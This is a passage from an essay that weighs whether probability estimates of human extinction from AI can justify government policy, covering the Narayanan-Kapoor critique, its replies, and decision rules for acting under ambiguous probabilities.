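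Governments can justify some crisis planning without a p(doom). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They identified three priorities: the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A government without a plan should write one, since doing so costs little. Strengthening a country's power grid costs far more, and a finance minister asked to fund it will want to know how likely the insurgency is.

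## The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In the summer of 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter. They think that if the finance minister asked an expert how likely the insurgency is, and the expert answered "10 percent", the minister shouldn't base policy on that answer.

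Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability estimate carries no weight without justification. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can justify an estimate with the frequency of an event in similar past cases, a calculation from a trustworthy model, or a record of good judgment. They argue that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to them. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on estimates of p(doom).

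Someone can accept either the claim about evidence or the claim about legitimacy without accepting the other. An official might agree that the estimates are poor but think a government may act on poor estimates, as governments do in wartime. Another might trust the estimates but think it wrong to impose burdens on people for reasons those people can't check.

### Past cases and models

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurer looks at, which is good enough for setting prices. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is even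 further from any precedent. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the risk much higher than they do, agrees that the choice of precedent doesn't tell us much about the risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, so the risk looks close to zero. He then counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier one always disappeared, so the risk looks close to 100 percent. (The second count may be too high, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors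 instead of being killed by them.) If neither count is decisive, the lack of a precedent can't justify either a low estimate or a high one.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people already have to reason about dangers with almost no precedents. Hickman's example is nuclear escalation. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still need to judge whether a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would make Russia more likely to use them. The example shows that officials sometimes have to act without a reference class, but not that they forecast well without one.

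Scientists can sometimes use a model to estimate the risk of a catastrophe nobody has seen. For a large asteroid impact, they can extrapolate the frequency from thousands of observed small impacts, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need, based on assumptions about the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a correct prediction would not help estimate the risk of losing control. In the earlier three-factor example, it would improve only the estimate of whether anyone builds such a system in time, which was already the best-supported factor.

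They also argue that a forecaster has to allow for the chance that a model is wrong, which no model can calculate, so the final number is always partly a guess. This is true, but it also applies to estimates of asteroid risk, so it can't be what makes AI estimates in particular unfit for policy.

### Judgment without a record

Forecasters who have no precedents or model can still ask people to trust them because of their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that success at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same forecaster's predictions about aliens, and extinction from AI is about as far as aliens are from the questions forecasters usually answer.

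They then use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record can't show skill at estimating very small risks. Forecasters F and G each judge a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. F does better than G only on the 1 percent of events whose true probability is below 1 percent, and only slightly.

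The floor, ε, is 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε² on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters who call an event nearly impossible before it happens. On the Brier score, the squared-gap measure that Friedman used, the advantage is of the order of ε³. Such a small advantage is too hard to distinguish from luck until each forecaster has judged about 1/ε⁴ events (100 million) on the logarithmic score, or about 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) on the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

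This conclusion is too strong. In the example, F and G judge different events, so chance affects their scores separately. If they judged the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough on either score. Someone testing a forecaster could also ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A few hundred questions could therefore expose someone who regularly says "1 percent" when the truth is one in a million. But passing this test would not show that a forecaster is also good at estimating extinction from AI.

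Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring could also raise the estimates, because a forecaster who says "zero" and is wrong gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score. They infer that an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they say more carefully that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, which may be above the median. For a government, this is hardly a bias, because the mean is the right figure for someone who has to make one decision without learning more, as the house fire and betting examples showed.

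Other incentives push estimates down. A risk threshold is the level of estimated risk above which a company or regulator restricts a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies' decisions depended on risk estimates, the companies could exploit the subjectivity of those estimates to produce low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor leave reasons for underestimation out of their essay because, they argue, people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. But who owes the public a justification has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low.

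Their evidence does support a low confidence level. They say forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence: a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. They don't assess the third, responsiveness, but say elsewhere that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind.

### What explicit numbers are good for

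Hickman thinks forecasters should state probabilities so that others can check them. If someone is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress, we should trust them less when they call AI overhyped. The 2022 tournament gives this only limited support, since participants' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

Forecasters can also use numbers to show how they would respond to news. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent.

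The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction from the attack alone, ten times the original estimate for extinction by any route. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that the attack would make them "much more worried".

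In another example, a commenter on the newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, multiplied the probabilities of five steps to an AI takeover (95, 65, 20, 50 and 15 percent) and got about 1 percent. Someone else challenged the steps one by one, objecting for instance that the commenter was too optimistic about controlling powerful systems. Neither had better data than the forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, but they found out where they disagreed.

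Hickman's best practical example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast was 34 percent on 15 December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent by 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. In the same period, one news outlet ran an article saying Russia would not invade. Readers could use the probability as a running summary of confusing evidence. But the question had a short deadline and a clear answer, and governments knew a lot about how armies prepare for war. An estimate of extinction risk could rise just as smoothly from 5 to 15 percent without anyone learning whether the change was in the right direction.

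### Does refusing to give a number help?

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". On the Bayesian view, anyone with an opinion about an event can give it a probability and revise that probability as evidence arrives.

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander accepts that "50 percent" can describe both a fair coin and a process nobody understands, but he doesn't think the number has to convey how much the speaker knows. A leading philosopher of religion and a teenager can both answer "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists, and listeners who want to know how much thought went into an answer can ask.

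Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to governments relying on these particular probabilities, so the charge of misunderstanding is mostly wrong. Alexander's advice to ask forecasters about their numbers also works better in conversation than in politics. A voter can't question Evan Hubinger about his 10 percent estimate, and a legislator who did might get only another number.

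A more damaging reply is that a government can't avoid judging likelihood by refusing to use numerical estimates. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that preparing for one possible future often makes things worse in another, so any choice of priorities reflects a view about which is more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which requires comparing the probability of extinction with and without restrictions.

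Critics of the estimates could fairly respond that comparing two risks takes less evidence than estimating either one. A doctor may know that smoking raises a patient's risk of cancer without knowing how large that risk is. But a government deciding how much to spend, or how much freedom to restrict, also needs a rough idea of the size of the risk.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

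Narayanan and Kapoor think governments must justify the forecasts they act on, unlike someone giving odds on the Kentucky Derby, whom listeners can ignore. They think it wrong for a state to restrict anyone's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They are particularly concerned about policies that burden some people more than others, such as restrictions on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from those models would have to give them up because of a risk they may not believe in.

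This is a good reason not to base a law on an unexplained number, even one from a distinguished source. But the principle requires reasons, which a government could give without quoting a p(doom). It could publish the steps by which it thinks AI might escape control, the tests that support each step and the best objections, for people to debate. A probability with a low confidence level and a full explanation would meet the standard better than a vague warning, although many reasonable people would still reject it.

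A government could also justify regulation by a rule that doesn't require a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify intervention on AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein intends the principle for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, and he wants governments to choose the methods that minimise costs. European law already has a similar rule, the precautionary principle, which the EU's General Court has interpreted as putting the protection of health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests.

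The public can debate such a rule before anyone applies it, which partly answers the worry about legitimacy. But officials would still have to decide which catastrophes are credible enough for the rule to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't prepare much for alien invasions. Presumably this is because governments consider an invasion very unlikely.

The legitimacy principle also seems to count against leaving AI companies alone. People who think a company's next model could kill them haven't agreed to take that risk, and the belief that the model is safe is controversial too. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a liberal state normally needs a better reason to forbid something than to allow it. That is true of most activities, but governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Much of the dispute is about whether building advanced AI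 is more like publishing software or selling medicine, and forecasters have no special authority on that question.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a more flexible standard, that estimates should be more reliable the more heavily high-stakes decisions rely on them. A ministry could then use a poor estimate to decide whether to fund research, but would need a much better one to decide, from the estimate alone, whether a company may release a model.

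### Unreliability in both directions

If nobody can estimate the risk, confidence that it is negligible is also unjustified. Aryeh Englander made this point in the discussion on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He added that uncertainty doesn't show that governments should restrict AI.

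Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the version of this mistake that favours doing nothing, which is to infer that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, and his example is an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People would not relax just because they had no relevant data. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy outright, since they say governments should do something about the risk. They come closest when they go from saying the estimates are unreliable to listing policies that governments should reject.

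The starship example assumes that the ship is definitely coming, but people disagree about whether superintelligence is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* deals with this by separating the arrival of a technology from its effects. It argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The only number in this argument concerns when a technology will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI milestones more achievable than forecasts of extinction. The argument is weaker on what should follow, because "precautions" could mean anything from more testing to a worldwide ban, and a reader of the 2024 essay warned that the costs of restricting AI could be enormous too.

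Malcolm Sharpe also argued on AI Snake Oil that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, which a p(doom) doesn't include. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth, and everyone expects a mission to deflect it. The chance of extinction is then low, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. Similarly, someone might cite a low p(doom) to oppose a regulation when the forecaster had already assumed that regulation would be in place.

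Forecasters could avoid this by giving two probabilities, one with the policy and one without. Sharpe doubts this would work for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean. His conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a government considering a specific law only has to compare passing it with not passing it. But the difference between the two probabilities might be a fraction of a percentage point, and forecasters are unlikely to estimate that reliably when their estimates of the total risk differ more than a hundredfold.

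### Numbers from insiders

The critics who responded to Hubinger's post in 2026 were more concerned with how the public interprets a number. Shendruk argued that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the expert's reputation supports the number instead of data, and that the public is "being asked to trust the source, not the method". News reports encourage this. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) introduced Hubinger as a top Anthropic researcher. Its headline also slightly changed his claim, since a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone literally means a 10 percent chance that it will be able to do so.

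Gold questioned the reputation itself, noting that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that neither he nor Jacob Coxon had ten years of professional experience. The objection is weak if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because nobody has a record of predicting extinction, however long their career. Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on AI for decades, gives a similar figure.

Gold's more useful point is about who should be given numbers. He accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but he would prefer researchers to tell the public what could go wrong without giving a number. However, people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". Gold writes that AI poses "serious risks", and his readers can't tell whether he puts the chance of extinction at one in a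 million or one in fifty.

Harford says some people make forecasts to improve decisions, while others want small talk, attention or a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised the predictions that came true. Harford also tells of an astrologer who had correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI. The king planned to execute the astrologer and asked him when he would die. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

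Harford doubts that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, and he is probably right. If two officials begin with "2 percent" and "20 percent", they have nothing to discuss until they explain their estimates, and by then each may feel obliged to defend a number. The estimates are more useful later, once the officials have agreed on the event and the deadline and want to find out which step of the argument they disagree about.

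These are good reasons to keep an unexplained number out of an interview or headline, but much weaker reasons to leave the number out of a briefing that explains it. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them, and don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an account, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only average researchers' answers.

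### Policies that do not depend on the estimate

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Hickman asked what range they had in mind.

The size of the risk of extinction from AI matters more for some policies than for others. Better pandemic surveillance, which Vermeer recommends, is worth having whether the risk is 0.01 percent or 20 percent. But the case for a treaty that stops companies from building more capable AI depends on the figure. At 0.01 percent, the treaty's drawbacks would probably far outweigh its benefits, while at 20 percent, failing to sign it could be disastrous.

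Narayanan and Kapoor gave more detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control, and proposed that policy should mainly aim to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They did not try to quantify probabilities, but described their forecast as the "median outcome", which is compatible with a substantial chance of worse outcomes. They also warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. To decide how much weight to give that warning, a government would have to judge how likely AI is to be a normal technology.

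Their tone has since changed more than their policy views. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation they founded with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, and call resilience the most neglected.

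Kapoor and colleagues also say they take recursive self-improvement (AI automating AI research) seriously. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, to get early warning of AI's effects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Such tests could supply some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing in 2024, at least about how soon far more capable systems might arrive.

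An early warning is useful only if somebody has decided how to respond to it. If the reviewers accept the agents' papers next year, governments could fund more resilience, which they should probably do anyway, or restrict the research. To choose restriction, they would need some idea of how likely such systems are to escape control, which the test would not have measured.

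## Acting on a probability held with low confidence

A government deciding whether to restrict AI research may have to rely on a poor estimate of the risk, because it may never get a well-founded one. According to standard decision theory, it should use the probability as it stands, however low its confidence, and consider its confidence only when deciding whether to learn more before acting. Other theorists would prepare for the worst probability that seems reasonable, and some critics would give less weight to weakly supported probabilities.

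### Restrict now or test first

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a restriction that causes a loss of 60 units would remove the risk entirely. At a 10 percent risk, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 units, which is more than the loss from the restriction. A government that cannot learn more should therefore adopt the restriction, whether its 10 percent estimate comes from years of study or a casual guess.

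The restriction breaks even at a risk of 60/1,000, or 6 percent, so the government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who know the range of a policy's benefits but can't give probabilities within it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing more.

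For AI, the break-even point often falls inside the range of estimates. In this example, it falls between the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent in the 2023 collaboration, so the two groups would disagree about the restriction. They might agree if the loss were larger. For a loss of 100,000 units, the break-even risk is 0.06 percent, so even the sceptics' estimate would justify paying 60 units to remove the risk.

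Confidence starts to matter when the government can learn something before it decides. The two earlier forecasters both said 10 percent, one because of a single pessimistic hypothesis (case A) and the other because every hypothesis implied the same risk (case B). Suppose the government can first run the earlier test, which is right about the pessimistic hypothesis 80 percent of the time.

In case A, there is a 32 percent chance of a positive result, which raises the risk to 25 percent. The government then restricts and pays 60. There is a 68 percent chance of a negative result, which lowers the risk to about 2.9 percent. The expected loss is then about 29, less than the cost of the restriction, so the government does nothing. The expected cost of testing first is

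0.32 × 60 + 0.68 × 29.4 ≈ 39.

Restricting at once costs 60 units, so the test is worth about 21. In case B, the risk is 10 percent whatever the result, so the government restricts either way at a cost of 60, and the test is worth nothing.

The 21 units are the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if it is made after learning something. Information has this value only if it could change the decision. If the restriction caused a loss of 20 units instead of 60, the government in case A would restrict even after a negative result, so the test would have no value even though it would change the estimate a lot.

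The calculation so far assumes that nothing goes wrong during the test. Each percentage point of risk that builds up during that time adds 10 units to the expected loss. If waiting adds more than about 2 percentage points, the government should restrict at once.

It could also impose a temporary restriction while it runs the test. If this pause costs 10 units and removes the risk in the meantime, the total expected cost is about 49, still below 60. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, supports this approach for irreversible harms. He argues that regulators who know little about how large or likely such a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

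Low confidence can also give a sceptic a reason to investigate. Suppose someone thinks the pessimistic hypothesis has only a 6 percent chance of being correct, and that the risk is 50 percent if it is correct and zero otherwise. Their overall estimate is 3 percent, which is too low to justify the restriction, and the expected loss from doing nothing is 30. The same test would cut the expected loss to about 20, because a positive result would raise their estimate to about 10 percent, high enough to justify the restriction.

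Low confidence therefore changes the value of research, delay and reversible measures. It doesn't by itself reduce the risk, since the expected loss from doing nothing is 100 units in both case A and case B.

A critic could object that the reliability of the test and the added risk from waiting are guesses too. Sunstein similarly argues that the lack of information that makes delay attractive usually stops agencies from calculating its costs and benefits. Officials can still ask what result would change their decision and whether anyone could obtain it in time. If they can't name such a result, calling for more research amounts to choosing the current policy.

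### Preparing for the worst probability in a range

Many people would treat the two 10 percent estimates differently even if they couldn't learn anything more. In the 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colours match.

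| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often prefer a bet on "red" to a bet on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that they think red is more likely. But yellow wins in both of the two-colour bets, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that they think black is more likely.

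People dislike ambiguity, which means not knowing which probabilities apply. Ellsberg collected his answers outside any controlled experiment, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. But he found that a number of thoughtful people, including the statistician Leonard Savage, stuck to their choices after he pointed out that those choices violated Savage's axioms.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that such people might be following. They calculate an action's expected payoff from their best estimate and again from the worst probability they consider reasonable, then combine the two:

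ρ × (payoff on best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (payoff on worst reasonable probability).

Here ρ is their confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. If ρ is one quarter and the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, the bet on black is worth ¼ × $33.33 + ¾ × $0, or about $8, compared with $33 for the bet on red.

A stricter rule uses no best estimate. A person starts with a set of probabilities, finds the lowest expected utility each action could have under them, and chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they followed this rule.

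One of the conditions is uncertainty aversion. Suppose someone has no preference between betting on red and betting on black from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. If they toss a fair coin to choose the colour, their chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the mix. Someone averse to uncertainty will like the coin toss at least as much as either bet.

Now suppose the government's range for the AI risk is 1 to 30 percent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 10 to 300 units, and the restriction costs 60. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the government compares 300 with 60 and imposes the restriction. It would do so even if it thought 2 percent was the most plausible figure. Under Ellsberg's milder rule, with 2 percent as the best estimate, it would impose the restriction unless ρ was above about 0.86.

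The rule favored caution in that case only because the restriction's cost was certain. Suppose the restriction might push AI development into a less careful country, with a chance of between 0 and 25 percent of causing an equally large disaster there. Its worst expected cost is then 60 + 250, or 310 units. That is more than the 300 units for doing nothing, so under the rule the government should do nothing. If the top of the second range were 20 percent, the worst expected cost would be 260 units and the government should restrict. The choice depends entirely on the upper ends of the two ranges, which are probably the numbers with the least evidence.

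Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they could use this rule to argue against restricting AI. Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favour familiar courses of action, because people know the risks or think they do. With AI, it is hard to say which course is familiar. Companies are already competing to build more capable systems, but if they succeed, those systems will be unlike any that have existed before.

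Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reject this treatment of ranges. They argue that a range always implies a single estimate, and that someone with no reason to favour any part of the range should act on its midpoint, which is 15.5 percent for a range of 1 to 30 percent. Sunstein replies to this kind of reasoning that equal weights are as arbitrary as any others. Equal weighting can also mean giving the same weight to each doubling of the risk, instead of to each percentage point, which makes the average about 8.5 percent. Both averages justify a restriction costing 60 units, but only the midpoint justifies one costing 100.

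### Giving weak numbers less weight

Sunstein quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, whose example supports ignoring some probabilities altogether. A political scientist could probably give a figure for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. If a 10 percent estimate of extinction is only slightly better founded than that figure, a government might count it as 5 percent. The expected loss would then be 50 units, which would no longer justify the cost of the restriction.

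Discounting also protects governments from claims that combine a tiny probability with an enormous loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes an AI safety institute that a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, founded. Gowers says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular view of the risk, but he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

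The arithmetic is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point. But it is hard to see what evidence could show that the institute's work would reduce the risk by that much. If the true reduction were a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000. That might still justify a small institute, but the example shows that multiplying an unsupported estimate by a large population can easily make the result look decisive.

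The standard objection to discounting, described earlier, is that it counts the same doubts twice. It is also unclear which probability to discount. Halving a 10 percent chance of extinction raises the chance of survival from 90 to 95 percent, although both estimates rest on the same poor evidence. Halving both probabilities gives 5 and 45 percent, which no longer add up to 100.

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that caution also shifts probabilities in different directions depending on what people hope for. A cautious analyst will give a lower probability that the government has found a wanted terrorist, but a higher probability that terrorists are about to attack. They conclude that caution should affect how a decision-maker values the outcomes, not the probabilities. This seems right if the forecaster has already averaged over their doubts. If they haven't, an official can reasonably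 adjust the estimate up or down.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) quotes the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the rule excludes doing nothing merely because nobody has proved the danger, but officials still need some idea of the risk to know which measures are cost-effective.

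Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so a company would have to show that its next AI model was safe before building it. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a principle this strong forbids every option, since regulation and inaction also create risks. For example, if AI would speed up the search for new medicines, a government that delayed it couldn't prove that the delay was harmless.

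The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second option. Gardiner borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
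- They care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option.
- The risky option could end in something they can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which again takes a rough judgment of its probability.

Extinction clearly meets the last of Rawls's conditions, and many critics of p(doom) would say that AI meets the first. The second is much harder to satisfy, because a patient whose disease AI might help to cure cares a great deal about the possible gains. But someone who expects people to get the same benefits from safer AI a few decades later might not mind waiting.

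Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Most people accept some of these trade-offs, such as letting laboratories study dangerous viruses to develop vaccines.

### Policies that do well across the whole range

A government can sometimes avoid choosing a single probability by looking for a policy that does well under every probability it considers plausible. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one action over another if its expected utility is at least as high under each of those probabilities. If only its worst-case expected utility is higher, the choice is "subjectively rational".

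For a range of 1 to 30 percent, the restriction is better than doing nothing by the second standard but not by the first, because it costs too much if the risk is below 6 percent. Suppose the government also has a measure that costs 4 units and halves the risk.

| Expected cost if the risk is | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Cheap measure | 9 | 54 | 154 |
| Full restriction | 60 | 60 | 60 |

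The cheap measure is better than doing nothing at every level of risk, so the sceptic and the worried researcher can both support it. At 10 percent, it is also slightly better than the full restriction. Once the measure is in place, only half the risk remains for the restriction to remove, so adding the restriction is worthwhile only if the original risk was above 12 percent.

The main objection is that a government may do too little if it looks only for policies everyone can support. If the risk is 30 percent, the expected cost is 154 units under the cheap measure and 60 under the full restriction. People who agree on the cheap measure still have to decide whether to go further, and for that they need a view of how large the risk is.

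### The bin Laden raid

Before the 2011 raid in Abbottabad, President Obama heard estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. He complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, settled on about 50/50.

They think this gave the sceptics too much weight. Four of the estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, average about 69 percent. The lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. In an interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said officials should have given the president one estimate, such as 65 percent, together with the range of views and how much the estimate might soon change.

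Kay disputes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama was estimating the odds at all, and stresses that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. The Washington Times reported that Obama later called it "a 55/45 situation", though that may also have been a figure of speech.

The disagreement may not have mattered much to the decision. Suppose a raid that found bin Laden was worth 100 units, a raid on the wrong house was worth minus 50, and doing nothing was worth zero. The raid would then be worth ordering if the probability that he was there was above one third. Obama's 50 percent and the average of 69 percent are both well above that.

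Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the decision would depend on the lowest estimate, which came from the Red Team. If that estimate was 40 percent, the raid is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or 10 units, so Obama should order it. If it was 30 percent, the raid is worth −5 units, so he shouldn't. Accounts of the meeting differ about which it was. Unless someone first checks which estimates are reasonable, the rule seems a poor one for this case, because it lets a team told to be sceptical decide the outcome.

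Friedman and Zeckhauser also invented three scenarios to show when waiting would help. Each starts with a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the compound, which makes an immediate raid worth 55 units on the values above.

In the least promising scenario, officials have run out of ways to learn more, and in a month they will put the chance that bin Laden is in the house at 60, 70 or 80 percent. Obama would order the raid in each case, so waiting gains nothing. In the most promising scenario, officials have a 35 percent chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15 percent chance of confirming that he isn't, and a 50 percent chance of ending up with the same estimate. Waiting then raises the expected value to 62.5 units, because Obama might avoid raiding the wrong house. But if the chance that bin Laden will leave in the meantime is more than 12 percent, an immediate raid is better.

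By the time Obama gave the order, his view was closer to the least promising scenario. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show which estimate was best, since he could also have been there if the true odds had been 40 percent.

### The one percent doctrine

Ten years earlier, Vice President Dick Cheney had treated a small probability very differently. In November 2001, the CIA told him that bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads from his book of the same name, in which Cheney responds that the government had to treat even a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Cheney added that it was "not about our analysis".

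A nuclear attack would be so terrible that a 1 percent chance of one can justify a large response, and Cheney may have meant only that. Taken literally, his rule requires treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty. In the cost example, a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 units justifies paying up to 10 units to remove it, but someone who treated the loss as certain would pay up to 1,000.

The rule also contradicts itself when two small risks call for opposite responses. If there is a 1 percent chance that a country will give terrorists a bomb, and a 1 percent chance that invading it will lead to something equally bad, the government has to treat both outcomes as certain.

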